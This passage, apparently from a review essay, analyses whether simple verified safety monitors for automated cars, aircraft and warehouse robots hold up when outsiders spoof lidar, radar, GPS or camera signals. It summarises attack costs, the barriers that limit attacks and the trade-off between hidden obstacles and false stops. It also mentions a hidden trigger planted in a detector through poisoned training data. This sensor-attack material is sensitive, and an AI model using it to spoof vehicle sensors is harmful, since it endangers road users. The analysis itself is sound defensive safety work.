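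The researchers also ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from recorded traffic, in which 7,565 obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison with the dataset's labels flagged 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to labels larger than the obstacle and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split in two, which left no missed obstacles. Many of the 7,565 are probably the same vehicle in successive scans, so the test covered fewer distinct obstacles.

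The main objection is that the proof covers a narrower task than keeping the car safe. Chow and colleagues point out that a parking barrier can fall between two rows of a lidar scan, and that a paper bag can look the same as a falling rock. They also claim that a monitor with its own simple perception cannot be verifiable, honest and sound at once. One of their examples is automatic emergency braking, which is not sound because it may act too late to prevent a collision. Monitors that use the car's full perception system can be honest and sound, but engineers cannot verify them.

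In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) give the monitor some learned information again to reduce needless braking. Their earlier monitor can only order a full stop, and it treats every obstacle in view as if it stood in the car's lane. The new one also receives lane lines from a neural network. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores the rest. They prove that the old guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the lane lines are correct, and argue that a car with wrong lane lines would be unsafe anyway.

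That argument is weaker against an attacker, who can cause two errors together. Suppose a lane error alone leads to a dangerous action in 10% of cases, a missed obstacle alone does so in 50%, and a lane error misleads the new monitor in 80%. If both errors occur, the paper's formulas give a 10% risk of a dangerous action with the old monitor, 46% with the new one and 55% with none. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, and neither monitor's guarantee covers this case. But Zhang and colleagues list attacks in which a printed patch shifts the detected lane, and such a patch could now mislead a monitor that previously used only lidar.

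### Premise 2: the proof assumes truthful measurements

Bansal and colleagues explicitly assume that all sensors provide correct and timely measurements, and leave sensor failures to other methods. The proof in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* requires every laser beam to return from the first solid object it meets. The paper names two exceptions: particles in the air, such as fog or dust, and "adversarial objects" with extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces, a category that includes mirrors.

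Chow and colleagues write that a safety argument must show that outside interference cannot make the trusted base fail. They probably had software isolation in mind, but their trusted base includes the sensors, and a lidar that someone can spoof from the roadside does not meet this condition.

A theorem in *Synergistic Simplex* leads to the same conclusion. Under the theorem, the monitor must not use the output of any learned function that also feeds the learned obstacle detector, because a fault in that function could mislead both the monitor and the detector. The lidar also feeds both, so the same reasoning would apply to it if the paper did not assume that the lidar has no faults.

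The best objection is that a proof can rest on a weaker assumption than fully accurate measurements. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* accepts distances overestimated by up to 10 cm plus 5%, about 1.5 m at 28.2 m, and a braking monitor can allow for that with a buffer. A monitor with enough channels can also tolerate some that are entirely false. The premise should therefore be that the proof assumes enough measurements are accurate to within a stated bound. This version seems sound, but it means an attacker has to exceed the bound or corrupt more channels than the design allows for.

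### Premise 3: outsiders can falsify the measurements at a bearable cost

In 2022, Xu and colleagues put the cost of laser attacks on lidar and radio attacks on radar above $1,000, satellite spoofing both above and below $1,000, and stickers that mislead camera software below $100. The mirrors that forced an automated vehicle to brake in 2025 cost about $60, while the attack on a car travelling at 60 km/h cost about $12,000. Near conflict zones, airliners also receive false satellite signals that were not aimed at them.

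Money is therefore a weak barrier. In their 2025 review, Zhang and colleagues looked for other barriers by following each attack from the sensor through the vehicle's software to its physical effect. They found several reasons why laboratory attacks may not cause harm:

- Other sensors may contradict the false one. Few of the attacks faced sensor fusion in tests.
- Attackers rarely control the error precisely. Weather, lighting and aiming interfere, and many published attacks assume full knowledge of the victim's software, which an outsider would seldom have.
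- Many attacks have to last. Tracking software tolerates an occasional missed detection, and in one study misleading the prediction software over six frames was much harder than over one.
- Objects close to the vehicle are harder to fake or hide, because the sensor records them in more detail.
- Real driving software differs from laboratory versions. Apollo, for example, smooths the paths of other vehicles before it predicts their movement, and may make no prediction for a parked car.
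- Indirect errors, such as a misread sign or a wrong prediction, cause a crash only in particular scenes.

Zhang and colleagues studied complete driving systems, but a simple monitor lacks much of the software that creates these barriers. The table applies the barriers to a monitor that reads one lidar and brakes when any point is near. The entries follow from the monitor's rule and are not results from the review.

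| Barrier | Forcing a stop | Hiding an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Other sensors | None | None for the monitor, but the driving software may still avoid the obstacle |
| Precision | Low, since any point within 28.2 m is enough | High, since all the near points must disappear |
| Duration | One scan | About twelve scans in a row |
| Closeness | Low, since the false object can be 25 m away | Rises, since an obstacle at half the distance returns about four times as many points |
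| Unknown software | Low, since the rule is simple | Low |
| Particular scene | None | The car must already be heading for the obstacle |

So the barriers still protect fairly well against a hidden obstacle, but hardly at all against a false stop.

### Cheaper ways to cause a crash

Another objection to the premise on cost is that an attacker doesn't need a laser to cause a crash. Someone at the roadside can put a heavy object on the road behind a bend, which endangers human drivers too. Anyone who only wants an automated car to stop can step in front of it. This objection seems right for an attacker who is already at the roadside and wants to harm one particular car.

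The argument is less convincing for attacks that are remote, deniable or able to reach many victims, and satellite spoofing can be all three. One transmitter can affect every receiver within its range, from far away, and a false position may look like an equipment fault. An object on the ground cannot do that to an airliner at cruising height.

Attacks on lidar fall in between. The attacker or a device has to be within sight of the car, and Xu and colleagues class laser spoofing as an active attack because it exposes the attacker while it is under way. Stickers and placed objects work after the attacker has left, but investigators can find them, whereas laser light leaves nothing on the road. After a crash, the car's recording would show a scan without the pedestrian, and investigators might blame the sensor or the software, although they could recognise the random pattern of a flood if they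 looked for it. A roadside device could also target only automated cars, or keep stopping them at the same place for days. A fleet operator might therefore have more reason to worry about lidar attacks than an individual passenger.

### Premise 4: the false measurements survive the checks

Forged satellite signals that are consistent with one another pass the receiver's own test, and a slow drift can go undetected in a comparison with inertial sensors. Zhang and colleagues judge that runtime software checks on a vehicle's planned actions work better against large or persistent deviations than against subtle ones.

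They list twelve attack paths they consider underexplored. Some corrupt two sensors at once, such as a camera and a lidar, or a satellite receiver and an inertial unit, so that comparing the two doesn't reveal the attack. Others introduce a small error that tracking or prediction software then enlarges. One combines several attacks over time, for example to keep a vehicle stuck at a junction indefinitely.

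They tried three of these paths on recorded driving data, by inserting errors into the software:

- A false label that changed a nearby car into a motorcycle for half a second made the software discard the car's history and stop predicting its movement.
- A one-second delay in the lidar data made a detector that combines lidar and camera miss a vehicle 10 m ahead.
- An error of less than 1 m in the car's own position made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

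The false label and the false prediction would not affect the braking monitor, because it neither classifies objects nor predicts their movement. A delay would affect it, because at 60 km/h a one-second-old scan places a stationary obstacle 16.7 m too far away. The monitor therefore has to check the age of each scan. A position error affects monitors that use a map, such as terrain warning systems.

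The best objection is that none of these three experiments attacked a real sensor. Zhang and colleagues say that a full assessment needs real-world tests. They also note that many attacks are too imprecise or too brief to stay consistent over time and space, so a designer can check measurements for that consistency. Too few attacks have faced such checks to establish this premise for vehicles in general. The premise is also needed only for missed interventions, since a false measurement that fails a check can still stop the car.

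### Learned perception under the same attack

Outsiders can attack the signal with or without a monitor, because a neural network that detects obstacles reads the same lidar, radar or camera signals. The network also adds failures of its own. Zhang and colleagues describe ordinary cardboard and signs that misled lidar software, and manipulated training data that planted a hidden trigger in a detector. Twelve of their 34 categories of attack use patches, projected images or light against cameras, and these do not affect a monitor that reads only lidar.

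| Cause | Learned perception | Simple lidar monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual object on the road | May miss it | Detects it if it is big enough and reflects the laser |
| Sticker or printed patch | May miss or misplace an object | No effect |
| Manipulated training data | May contain a hidden trigger | No effect, since it has no training data |
| Input designed to slow the software | Late detection, by over 8 s in some tests | Little effect, since its steps are fixed and simple |
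| A few false near points | May detect a car if the pattern is right | Brakes if it acts on a few points |
| Scattered false points | Often detects nothing | Brakes if some are near |
| Real points removed | Misses the obstacle | Misses it too, unless it has a rule for missing echoes |

With an 8-second delay, a car at 60 km/h travels 133 m before its software detects the object. By comparison, the algorithm analysed in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* took 40 milliseconds to process a scan of 169,600 points on a small onboard computer.

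The table's last three rows rest on inference, because the experiments closest to this comparison did not test a learned detector and a simple check under the same attack. Sato and colleagues tested both kinds of software, but with different lidars, speeds and targets. Bansal and colleagues compared a learned driving system with and without a simple monitor, in a simulation where they made the learned detector miss an obstacle. But the lidar readings stayed correct, so their experiments show how the monitor handles the network's mistakes, not an attack on the signal.

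Researchers could test this directly by recording the scans from one attacked lidar, giving them to both a neural network and a verified geometric detector, and counting the missed obstacles and false stops for each.

### When a monitor removes a failure and when it adds a switch

If a monitor can only brake, and braking is always safe, adding it cannot make the car more likely to hit an obstacle. With the monitor, the car hits an obstacle only if the learned software and the monitor both fail to react to it, and the software's failure alone would have caused the crash without the monitor. An attack that hides an obstacle from both would therefore also have worked without the monitor.

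However, adding a monitor can only make false stops more frequent, because the car now stops if either the learned software or the monitor detects something that is not there. The size of the increase depends on which sensors the two share.

Giving the monitor a different sensor from the learned software makes it harder for an attacker to hide an obstacle, but adds a way to force a stop. If the software steers by camera and the monitor reads lidar, the attacker has to deceive both sensors to hide an obstacle, for example with a sticker and a laser at the same time. However, a false lidar wall now stops the car, which would not happen if the car had no lidar. If the software and the monitor use the same lidar, one attack can hide an obstacle from both, but a false wall might have stopped the car even without the monitor.

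Even when the monitor shares a lidar with the driving system, it can give attackers another way to make the car brake. Randomised firing in newer lidars made the neural networks that Sato and colleagues tested much less likely to detect a false car. But a monitor that brakes for a few near points would probably still react to the scattered false points, losing part of that protection.

Three circumstances can make the monitor harmful overall:

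- Braking may be dangerous, as on a motorway with close traffic behind.
- The intervention may replace a correct action with a wrong one. A car that would have steered round a fallen branch may brake in front of it and be too close to stop.
- The designer may rely on the monitor to drive faster or to test the neural network less. An attack on the lidar then meets a car with less margin than it had before.

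The third of these is the best argument that the weak point has moved. Without that argument, the signal was already a weak point, and the monitor has removed others. The critic is still right about the safety argument itself, because once engineers have verified the monitor's code, the largest unproved assumption is that the measurements are correct.

### Aircraft, public roads and warehouses

Aviation near conflict zones best supports the critic's argument. Interference affects hundreds of flights a day, and the forward-looking terrain warning depends on the satellite position, so the signal is this function's weak point. The monitor still protects crews who would otherwise fly into a mountain without realizing it, but only where they still trust its warnings. An automatic recovery that relied on satellite position alone would be a poor choice in such regions.

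For public roads, the evidence about attacks on lidar and radar comes from experiments, whereas investigators have documented fatal crashes in which the driving software missed or dismissed an obstacle. At city speeds, a monitor that reduces such crashes is probably worth the added risk of false stops. This is less clear at motorway speeds, because a false stop can itself cause a crash. The balance could also change if attacks became common, which can happen quickly. In aviation, reports of interference around the Baltic multiplied within two years.

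In a fenced warehouse, outsiders have little access and the robots are slow. Xu and colleagues note that indoor vehicles cannot use GPS, and that their lower speed can reduce the damage from a crash. A robot at 1.5 m/s has less than a hundredth of the energy per kilogram of a car at 60 km/h, and it can usually stop without endangering anybody. But Xu and colleagues also describe these vehicles as having few, inexpensive sensors, so a monitor has less to compare a marker with. The most likely attacker is someone with permission to be there, and the most likely result is a stopped fleet. An employee who accidentally hangs a marker in the wrong place can also stop the fleet, so the operator needs to inspect the markers even if nobody attacks them.
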